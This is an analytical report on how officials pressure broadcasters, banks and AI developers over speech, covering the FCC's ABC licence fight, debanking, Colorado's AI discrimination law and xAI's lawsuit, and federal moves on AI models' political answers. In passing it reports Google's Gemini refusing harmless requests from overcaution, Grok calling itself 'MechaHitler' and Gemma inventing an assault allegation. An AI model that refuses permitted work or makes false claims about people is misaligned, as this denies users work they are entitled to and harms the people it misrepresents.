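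The FCC rarely took away a licence over fairness. One exception was WXUR, a Pennsylvania station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire. The FCC refused to renew its licence, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. Fairness was not the only ground, as the FCC also accused the owners of misleading it about the programmes they planned to broadcast.

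Defenders of the fairness doctrine argue that it added speech without removing any, since a station could broadcast any opinion if it also made room for others. From 1967 the FCC used the doctrine to make stations that carried cigarette advertisements give free time to messages about the dangers of smoking, which few stations would otherwise have broadcast. Supporters also point to WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, which kept civil rights advocates off the air for years. The FCC renewed its licence despite complaints, and a federal court overturned the renewal in 1969. The doctrine's supporters also included conservatives such as the campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, who wanted to keep it because she thought it was her best chance of getting on to hostile networks.

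By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and in August 1987 the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine.

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa counted radio stations by format, grouping news, talk and public affairs as "informational". Between 1987, when the doctrine ended, and 1995, the informational share of AM stations rose severalfold, and the share of FM stations rose by a smaller amount. These shares should have fallen if the doctrine had been keeping such programmes on the air.

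Repeal probably does not explain the whole increase. AM stations were losing music listeners to FM and needed other programming, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. The growth on FM is harder to explain by AM's troubles. A count of formats also measures the amount of discussion rather than its balance, since a station that broadcasts one opinion all day counts the same as one that broadcasts several. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that radio needed the doctrine to discuss public issues, but it does not show whether individual listeners heard more than one side when the doctrine was in force.

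### The FCC's licence threats of 2025 and 2026

After 1987 the FCC still had its licensing power and an older policy against "news distortion". The legal test for distortion is strict. According to TechFreedom's *“Fake Polls,” News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026), an open letter from speech-law scholars and campaigners, the FCC must show deliberate distortion rather than error, with evidence from outside the broadcast that involves the station's management.

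In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, FCC staff dismissed four complaints about content. A conservative group had filed three against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, and the fourth objected to a Fox station's licence. Staff wrote that the agency should not be a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism". Six days later, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the agency revived the first three complaints but not the one about Fox, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). When ABC filed that document, almost two years had passed without a decision on the complaint against it.

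CBS was in a weaker position because its owner, Paramount, needed FCC approval for its sale to Skydance. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit in which President Trump accused CBS of editing an interview deceptively. The FCC approved the sale about three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Carr denied that the lawsuit affected the approval, and nobody has proved that it did. That November former FCC officials asked the agency to abolish the news distortion policy (Techdirt's *Former FCC Officials Push To Kill Dated ‘News Distortion’ Rule* (2025)).

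In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he told an interviewer, warning of "additional work for the FCC" if companies did not act. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and lifted the suspension five days later. ABC's lawsuit treats Carr's words as a threat but also describes the suspension as the network's own editorial judgement, which makes it harder to say how much his words influenced the decision.

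In April 2026 Jimmy Kimmel joked that the First Lady had the glow of "an expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the dinner the joke was about, and President Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply within 30 days to renew licences due to expire between 2028 and 2031. FCC rules allow such an order when it is "essential" to an investigation, but the agency had not used the procedure in many decades, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026).

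The FCC gave a different reason for the order. Its *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) said that the agency had spent a year investigating whether ABC's parent company, Disney, discriminated by race or sex in employment, and that Disney had answered inadequately. The FCC also argued that the stations could keep broadcasting during the review, and that companies with free use of a scarce public resource owe the public something in return. ABC replied that it had handed over more than 13,000 pages in this and a second FCC investigation. In July, Carr raised an issue that is difficult to connect with hiring when he said that ABC's decision not to broadcast a presidential address could also affect the renewals (Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026)).

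On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for its speech and wrote that "this is not a close case" (Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC said it expected to win in the end. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when a company goes to court (Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

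But the pressure had lasted for months by the time of the ruling. ABC said in August that its talk show *The View* had hosted no political candidate since February, when the FCC began investigating an appearance by a Democratic Senate candidate. It said producers had passed over several possible guests because of the FCC's actions. The FCC called any effects on ABC's speech minimal and self-inflicted. Carr had meanwhile said he saw no need to enforce the same equal-time rule for candidates on radio, where conservative hosts are prominent.

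### Reputation risk and debanking

Bank supervisors check that banks obey the law and can pay their debts. For decades they also considered "reputation risk", the chance that bad publicity would make a bank lose customers or money. The concern has a basis, since a rumour can start a run on a bank. But serving almost any unpopular customer may bring bad publicity, so an examiner who disapproved of a lawful trade could describe it as a threat to the bank's safety. Banks have good reason to heed such warnings, because examination results affect whether regulators let them merge or expand.

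This concern became a public controversy with Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. The department said it aimed to stop fraud by investigating the banks and payment companies that processed money for fraudulent merchants. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with high risk. The list included lawful businesses such as gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes.

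Investigators partly confirmed the critics' suspicions. Republican staff in the House of Representatives published emails in which one FDIC official wrote that he "literally cannot stand" payday lending. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used its list to target banks, and described the agency's role in Choke Point as inconsequential. But some bankers believed that the FDIC wanted them to avoid the businesses on the list. The inspector general later found that officials had pressed banks hard to stop lending against customers' expected tax refunds. Payday lenders sued, but in 2017 a judge refused them an injunction because they had too little proof that regulators had caused their banks to drop them. The Justice Department ended Choke Point that year.

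The alleged targets in later disputes included cryptocurrency firms and conservative groups. In letters from 2022 and 2023, the FDIC asked banks to pause cryptocurrency business. These letters are clearer evidence of pressure than anything from Choke Point, though cryptocurrency was also financially risky in those years. New York's financial regulator had already warned banks and insurers about the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association, which led to the Supreme Court case *NRA v. Vullo*.

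In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine of the largest had policies that disadvantaged people because of their political, religious or social views, or because of lawful business activities (Newsroom America). This finding groups gun makers with religious groups, and a bank's written policy does not prove that an examiner asked for it. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and considered reputation risk real. Banks also close accounts to comply with money-laundering law, which can forbid them to tell the customer why. This makes it very hard for outsiders to establish why any one account was closed.

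In 2025 the three main federal bank regulators told examiners to stop considering reputation risk, and in June 2026 they removed it from 15 joint guidance documents. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that a rule finished in August directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. These changes remove a convenient excuse for pressuring banks. But an August 2025 executive order told regulators to look for banks that had refused customers over politics or religion. Officials have to judge a bank's motives to do that, and a bank that wants approval for a merger may keep a risky customer to avoid a dispute.

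### From a technical power to control of speech

In both industries, officials' influence over speech began with a vague standard. "Public interest" and "reputation risk" are so broad that an official can present an objection to someone's opinions as a concern about something else. More precise wording helps less than one might expect. The news distortion test is fairly precise, but TechFreedom's letter describes Carr threatening stations over "fake polls" that the test almost certainly does not cover.

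Such a threat works only if the company needs something the official can withhold. Nixon spoke of the *Post*'s television stations because the newspaper needed no licence. The size of the possible loss matters as much as its likelihood. A 1% chance of losing a licence worth $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $10 million, so officials can influence a company with a penalty they hardly ever impose. AliKhan wrote that the "existential" danger of losing a licence was enough to chill an ordinary broadcaster (Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026)). A government licence to release an AI model would give officials similar leverage over its developer.

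Regulators often apply pressure without issuing an order that a court can review. The FCC argued that ABC could challenge only a final decision, and only in an appeals court. If Judge AliKhan had accepted this, the agency could have kept its review open for years without having to defend it. She rejected the argument but declined to forbid informal threats in general, because ABC could not specify what they would be. Banks have even less evidence to show a judge, because the law keeps most communications with their examiners secret.

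Finally, the power passes to the next administration. Democrats used the Fairness Doctrine against conservative preachers, and a few years later Nixon's aides looked to the FCC for help against the networks. In January 2025 the departing FCC leadership treated complaints against Fox and its rivals alike but left the news distortion policy in place, and its successors abandoned that restraint six days later.

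Such episodes are still exceptions. Prominent Republicans objected to the FCC's treatment of ABC, among them Senator Ted Cruz and Mark Fowler, who ran the agency under Reagan. ABC's stations have held their licences for up to 78 years without a refusal, and for most broadcasters renewal has been mainly paperwork. But for most of that time, the law would have let officials do much more than they did. Broadcasters were protected largely by custom, which a new chairman can abandon without asking Congress.

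## How did a law against AI discrimination become a dispute about political content?

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to enact broad restrictions on how private companies use AI, according to the National Law Review. The law addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Within two years, an AI developer and the federal government had gone to court to argue that it forced models to express the state's opinions about race. In that time the legislature had also replaced the law, before it took effect.

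### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, jobs, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The law covered a program that ranked job applicants but not one that only wrote jokes about politicians.

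The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of race, sex, age, religion, disability or another protected trait. "Impact" refers to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results between groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Such results are not always unlawful. American courts have accepted disparate-impact claims in employment since 1971, but an employer can defend an unequal result by showing that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business.

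Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination in the uses they intended and contracted for. They had to tell business customers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, how they had tested it for discrimination and what its limits were. If a developer found that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

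Deployers, the companies that used these systems, owed the same duty of care. They also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when AI would play a part in a decision. After an unfavourable decision, they had to explain the reasons, let the person correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, allow an appeal to a human. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid much of the paperwork.

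One exemption later became central to the dispute. The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A university could, for example, use AI to look for promising students at schools where it had rarely recruited.

### An accurate selector can fail the test

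Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. A perfectly accurate selector chooses exactly those people, so its selection rates are 60% and 40%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67. Federal agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 that generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact, so the selector's accurate choices could count as such evidence.

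The employer could reach 0.8 in several ways, and each introduces mistakes.

| Selector | Chosen from A | Chosen from B | Ratio | Qualified A applicants rejected | Unqualified B applicants chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| More from B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0 | 8 |
| Fewer from A | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |
| Same total of 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 5 | 5 |

If the employer takes more people from B, it hires 13% of B's unqualified applicants and none of A's. If it takes fewer from A, it turns away 17% of A's qualified applicants and none of B's. If it keeps the total at 100, 8% of A's qualified applicants lose places to 8% of B's unqualified ones.

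Critics are thinking of this kind of adjustment when they warn that discrimination law could make AI systems produce false results. But the guideline does not require the employer to adjust anything. If the selector accurately identifies the people who can do the job, the employer has a strong defence. The crudest adjustment may also be illegal, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An employer who wants a better ratio would normally look for another neutral way to select people, for example by dropping a test that has little to do with the work.

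### Why measures of fairness conflict

Real selectors make mistakes, and two mathematical results show that an imperfect selector cannot be fair to both groups in every reasonable sense. Alexandra Chouldechova proved one of them in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which concerned scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Applied to hiring, it links four quantities within each group:

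- *p* is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- *v* is the share of chosen applicants who are qualified.
- *m* is the share of qualified applicants whom the selector misses.
- *f* is the share of unqualified applicants whom it chooses.

They always satisfy this equation:

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Suppose that in both groups 75% of the people chosen are qualified and the selector misses 25% of qualified applicants. In group A it chooses 60 people, 45 qualified and 15 unqualified. Those 15 come from 40 unqualified applicants, so *f* is 37.5%. In group B it chooses 40 people, 30 qualified and 10 unqualified. Those 10 come from 60 unqualified applicants, so *f* is 16.7%. An unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to get a job as one from B, even though the other two measures are the same for both groups. The employer can equalise *f* only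 by letting *v* or *m* differ, unless the selector never chooses an unqualified person.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem about three conditions for fair scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). First, a score should mean the same thing in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 70% are qualified. Second, the average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of unqualified people should also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the scores predict perfectly who is qualified.

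The hiring example shows why. Call the average score of qualified applicants *x* and that of unqualified applicants *y*. The first condition makes each group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, and the other two make *x* and *y* the same in both groups:

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6 for group A

0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4 for group B

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that the selector is certain about everyone and always right.

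These theorems don't support either side in the Colorado dispute. A developer that leaves its model unadjusted also satisfies some measures of fairness and fails others. Mathematics cannot settle which measure matters most for a given decision, so somebody has to choose. SB 24-205 did not specify a measure. It required "reasonable care" and let the attorney general write rules about what that involved, which left room for a political choice about how to measure fairness.

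### When the records are wrong

The example assumes that the employer's records correctly show who is qualified. If past managers underrated people from group B, a selector trained on their judgements will repeat the error, and correcting it can make the selector more accurate.

Suppose that 50 applicants from B are qualified but only 40 are recorded as qualified. The selector misses 10 good candidates. If the employer finds and also hires 8 of them, the number of mistakes in group B falls from 10 to 2, and the ratio rises to 0.8. But if it picks 8 people at random from the 60 recorded as unqualified, it can expect to find only one or two of the overlooked candidates, and mistakes rise to about 15. A correction improves accuracy only if it uses better information than the records contain.

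In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues found racial bias in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This correction would have made the software better at its intended job. A duty to test for unequal results could expose such errors, but the results alone would not show whether a disparity came from a bad measure or a real difference between groups.

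### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. xAI makes six constitutional claims. Two are based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and two on the limits to a state's power over interstate commerce. One is that terms such as "historical discrimination" are too vague, and the last is based on the guarantee of equal protection.

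xAI's main speech claim has three steps. The company first argues that its choices about training data, fine-tuning and system prompts are expression, like the design of a video game or a social media feed. It then argues that it could not prevent disparate impact without changing those choices, so the state would be altering its message. Finally, it cites the diversity exemption as proof that Colorado objected only to unequal results it disliked, which would be viewpoint discrimination. Courts have not settled how far free-speech law protects a model's design. In its second speech claim, xAI argues that the disclosure duties made it talk about a subject it would rather not discuss.

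The equal-protection claim also depends on the exemption. xAI says a developer could adjust a model to favour some races and escape the law, while a developer that made no adjustment risked penalties of $20,000 per violation.

Parts of xAI's complaint conflict. xAI states that every way of complying would require changes to the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning, but in the same paragraph it cites research on reducing bias by changing the system prompt. A developer could give a hiring product its own prompt without changing the public chatbot. In its speech claim, xAI also describes existing civil-rights laws as aimed at intentional discrimination, but in its commerce claim it says they already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes". If the second description is right, Colorado's focus on outcomes was less new than xAI suggests.

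The complaint shows that developers build different values into their models. It mentions Google's image generator, which drew Vikings and popes as people of various ethnicities, and chatbots that disagreed about gun control. Neither example involves a decision about a job, a loan or a home, so they are weak evidence of what the Colorado law would have changed.

### The federal government joins the case

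On 24 April the court let the United States join the case on xAI's side. The judge had to allow this because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal-protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. One official accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

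The federal complaint makes a more careful argument about incentives. In a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), it predicts that companies would adjust their systems to remove disparities before any court had found them unlawful, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This is plausible, because a company that cannot tell whether its disparity is defensible may find it cheaper to adjust its results than to prepare a defence. But openly adjusting results by race would expose the company to lawsuits claiming that the adjustment was itself discriminatory, and the law never went into operation, so nobody knows how companies would have responded.

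The intervention was part of a wider federal campaign. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had singled out the Colorado law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission also targeted the law in a proposed policy statement. The Cato Institute (2026) took xAI's side and linked the case to three earlier speech cases that Colorado had lost at the Supreme Court.

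On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides, without ruling that the law was unconstitutional. The order forbids Weiser to investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It also applies to any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

### What replaced the law

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law long before xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have hastened the repeal. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025, and that month the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

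Legislators introduced the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It had sponsors from both parties, including Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the original law. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law |
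|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Developers must document systems for deployers | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Notice that AI will influence a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
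| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new law leaves discrimination to existing statutes. A developer or deployer can still be liable under those statutes when an automated system materially influences a decision, and a court will divide liability according to each company's fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because the law voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

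Disparate impact therefore remains an issue wherever existing law recognises it. But developers no longer have a special duty to look for it or report what they find, which removes an early warning and a source of leverage for officials. The state plans little enforcement, with the legislature funding less than half of one extra employee in the first year.

Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. He published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in a letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that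 this promise does not bind later decisions, which is a reasonable worry because Weiser leaves office in January. The Electronic Privacy Information Center reported that it and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the hearing.

The court case was still open in mid-November 2026, when its docket showed no ruling on any of xAI's claims. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction and revise its complaint. It will probably have to revise the complaint, because its main speech claim relied on the duty of care and its equal-protection claim relied on the diversity exemption, and neither provision exists any longer. Its objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation of out-of-state companies could survive in some form. Under the April order, Colorado cannot enforce the new law either until the court rules.

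### Ideology or civil rights?

The text of the 2024 law supports the civil-rights reading better. It regulated decisions about people, and nothing in it specified how Grok should answer a question about policing or affirmative action. It also excluded any obligation that would infringe free speech, although a court would still have had to decide which obligations did.

One clause came closer to regulating opinions. It listed chatbots as not high-risk if their usage policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. This had little legal effect, because a chatbot that played no part in a consequential decision was not high-risk anyway. But a cautious developer might have adopted such a policy, and the wording is broad enough to cover political answers. The 2026 version replaces this condition with a policy against using the chatbot's output in consequential decisions, and it expressly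 excludes search and content moderation.

Still, the law went beyond ordinary civil-rights law, which usually holds an employer responsible for a decision it has already made. Colorado also required the developer, perhaps in another state, to guard against unequal results in advance. xAI correctly argued that when the same model ranks job applicants and discusses politics, retraining it for the first task could change its answers in the second, but it did not show that this was unavoidable.

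The diversity exemption is the best evidence for reading the law as ideological. It permitted efforts to increase diversity but didn't require them, it covered widening a pool of applicants more clearly than choosing among them, and other discrimination laws still applied. Even so, the legislature wrote one side of a national argument into the definition of discrimination. A state that exempted only efforts to undo diversity programmes would invite the same objection from the other side. When Colorado removed the exemption, it kept most of the law's protections for applicants and borrowers, so those protections did not depend on the exemption.

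Neither version addressed catastrophic risk. A developer could comply with either one without checking whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. The April order also shows a danger of putting unrelated duties in one statute. It suspended uncontroversial rights, such as notice and correction of data, along with the disputed duty of care. It would also have suspended any rules on catastrophic risk in the law.

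## How have US federal and state officials tried to set the politics of AI models?

Colorado's discrimination law affected political answers only indirectly, if at all. Since 2025, other American officials have tried to influence those answers directly, through government purchasing, investigations, draft legislation and consumer-protection law. Most have said they were removing a political slant.

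### The complaint about biased models

Officials' favourite example is from February 2024, when users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of historical people and it drew Black and Asian people in German uniforms of the 1940s. It also drew the popes and Vikings that xAI later cited against Colorado. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, explaining that engineers had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

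The Google episode shows that steering a model for a social purpose can make its output false. It is weaker evidence about government's role, because Google blamed its own engineering and mentioned no official demand.

Many conservatives also regard President Biden's AI policy as censorship. His October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government and directed agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued in a December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, that officials were using such policies to make companies build censorship into AI. The order set no rule for how models answer political questions, but officials can apply pressure without a written rule, as the FCC has done with broadcasters. Proving the charge would take evidence that officials made particular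 demands and that companies changed their models in response.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

### Buying only "neutral" models

The July 2025 order on "woke AI" binds federal agencies and applies to developers through their contracts. It sets two principles for any language model an agency buys. "Truth-seeking" means the model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end its contract and charge it for removing the model.

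The White House budget office issued the implementing memo in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the memo discourages them from demanding model weights. Large developers already publish much of this material, so the paperwork adds little work for them. It is less clear how an agency would decide that a particular answer was partisan.

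Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, considers separately whether the government may impose such terms and whether it should. He thinks the order is probably constitutional, because a government can choose what it buys as long as it does not use its contracts to control what sellers say elsewhere. A developer might object that it cannot afford separate models for the government and the public, so the terms would in practice change the public product too. Rozenshtein finds this objection weak for two reasons. The order concerns only judgements that developers add intentionally, mostly in fine-tuning, and a developer can fine-tune one base model in several ways. A company can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

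He thinks complete neutrality is impossible, since every choice of training data and human feedback puts some values into a model. But he defends a weaker kind, in which a model does not volunteer firm opinions on contested issues without making clear that it is doing so. He argues that a government can reasonably prefer a model that informs people to one that preaches. He also welcomes the order's requirement to admit uncertainty, though he thinks the word "objective" will cause trouble.

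The order's preamble is much more partisan than its rules. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat" and lists left-wing excesses by earlier models. Rozenshtein pointed out that the preamble does not mention Grok, which had recently called itself "MechaHitler". He warned that everything good about the order depended on officials following its text, and that they could instead use purchasing to punish companies they considered too left-wing.

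The administration also changed guidance outside purchasing. In its AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, so companies can still test for all of these. A change at NIST's AI Safety Institute matters more for catastrophic risk, because the institute was set up largely to study dangerous capabilities. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute's new agreement with outside researchers had dropped its references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The institute was therefore asking its partners to work on political slant, though Wired did not establish how much of their time this took.

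### The Anthropic designation

In 2026, the Pentagon imposed a much heavier sanction on Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from government contracts on security grounds. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

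Courts have reached opposite conclusions about two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

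The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not about Claude's opinions. The government also has a serious interest in knowing that a supplier cannot disable or alter a system that soldiers depend on. But every developer can influence its models through training, system prompts and updates. If that ability is enough to justify the designation, officials could apply the designation to any developer they have a dispute with, including one whose chatbot gives answers they dislike. The "woke AI" order lets a company keep its contract by publishing a document, whereas Anthropic could remove the alleged risk only by giving up control of its own product.

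### Letters, subpoenas and a draft bill

State officials have tried using consumer-protection law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that companies might be deceiving customers if they advertised neutral answers but gave that ranking. He demanded records of how they selected or suppressed information. The Verge noted that Microsoft's chatbot had apparently refused to produce a ranking.

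A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no court could check it against a correct answer. Bailey's theory would have required proof that a company had secretly tuned its model against Trump, and the ranking alone could not prove that. But a demand for records is still a burden, and a developer can avoid the next one by making its chatbot refuse requests for such rankings.

In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Google's parent company, Alphabet, for its communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. Congress can hold a company in contempt for ignoring a subpoena. A week later Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask whether officials had pressed them to censor AI. Investigating such pressure is a proper task for a legislature, but companies also learn from the letters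 which kind of moderation the committee's majority dislikes.

Democratic-led states have focused on political content that people make with AI. California and Hawaii restricted deceptive election material, such as fake videos of candidates, and satirists challenged both states' laws in court. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites the resulting decisions as protecting AI-generated political speech. The laws regulated what people published and set no rules for developers on how a chatbot should discuss politics.

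Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed the most direct combination of safety rules and rules on political content. Her discussion draft of March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also require yearly independent audits of high-risk systems for viewpoint discrimination and discrimination based on political affiliation. "Viewpoint discrimination" here means bias in a private company's product rather than bias by a government. Federal and state attorneys general and private individuals could sue developers over harm. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

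Blackburn had a personal reason for concern because Google's Gemma model generated a false sexual-assault allegation against her in 2025. Google withdrew the model from a public testing site after she complained. Existing defamation law may already cover such an accusation. A viewpoint audit is a different remedy, because the auditor must decide what balanced answers look like before measuring any departure from them. If the same statute imposed both the audit and a duty of care, a developer negotiating with officials over a safety failure might also have to negotiate over its model's politics.

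### From marketing claims to deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest reach of the federal bodies involved, because it can act against companies that sell nothing to the government. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws. In it, he told the FTC to explain how Section 5 would preempt state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". He also told the Commerce Department to identify such laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI rules.

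The FTC responded in July 2026 by proposing a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In the announcement, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and said the final policy would advance the president's goal of expanding American dominance in AI.

The FTC's reasoning begins with how AI companies advertise their models. Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such phrases that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to do what users ask as faithfully as technology and resources allow, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Users then rely on that promise when they ask about their health, money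 or relationships. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the FTC cited a figure of more than 90% for the share of users who do no further fact-checking.

The FTC thinks a company deceives its users if it trains a model to pursue an aim it hides from them. Its example is a developer that changes the answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". Under the agency's ordinary test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC thinks secret steering would meet this test because users have no reason to expect it.

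The FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, so an error caused by technical limits, such as an invented court case, would not itself count as deception. The developer could still break the law by misstating how often its model makes such errors.

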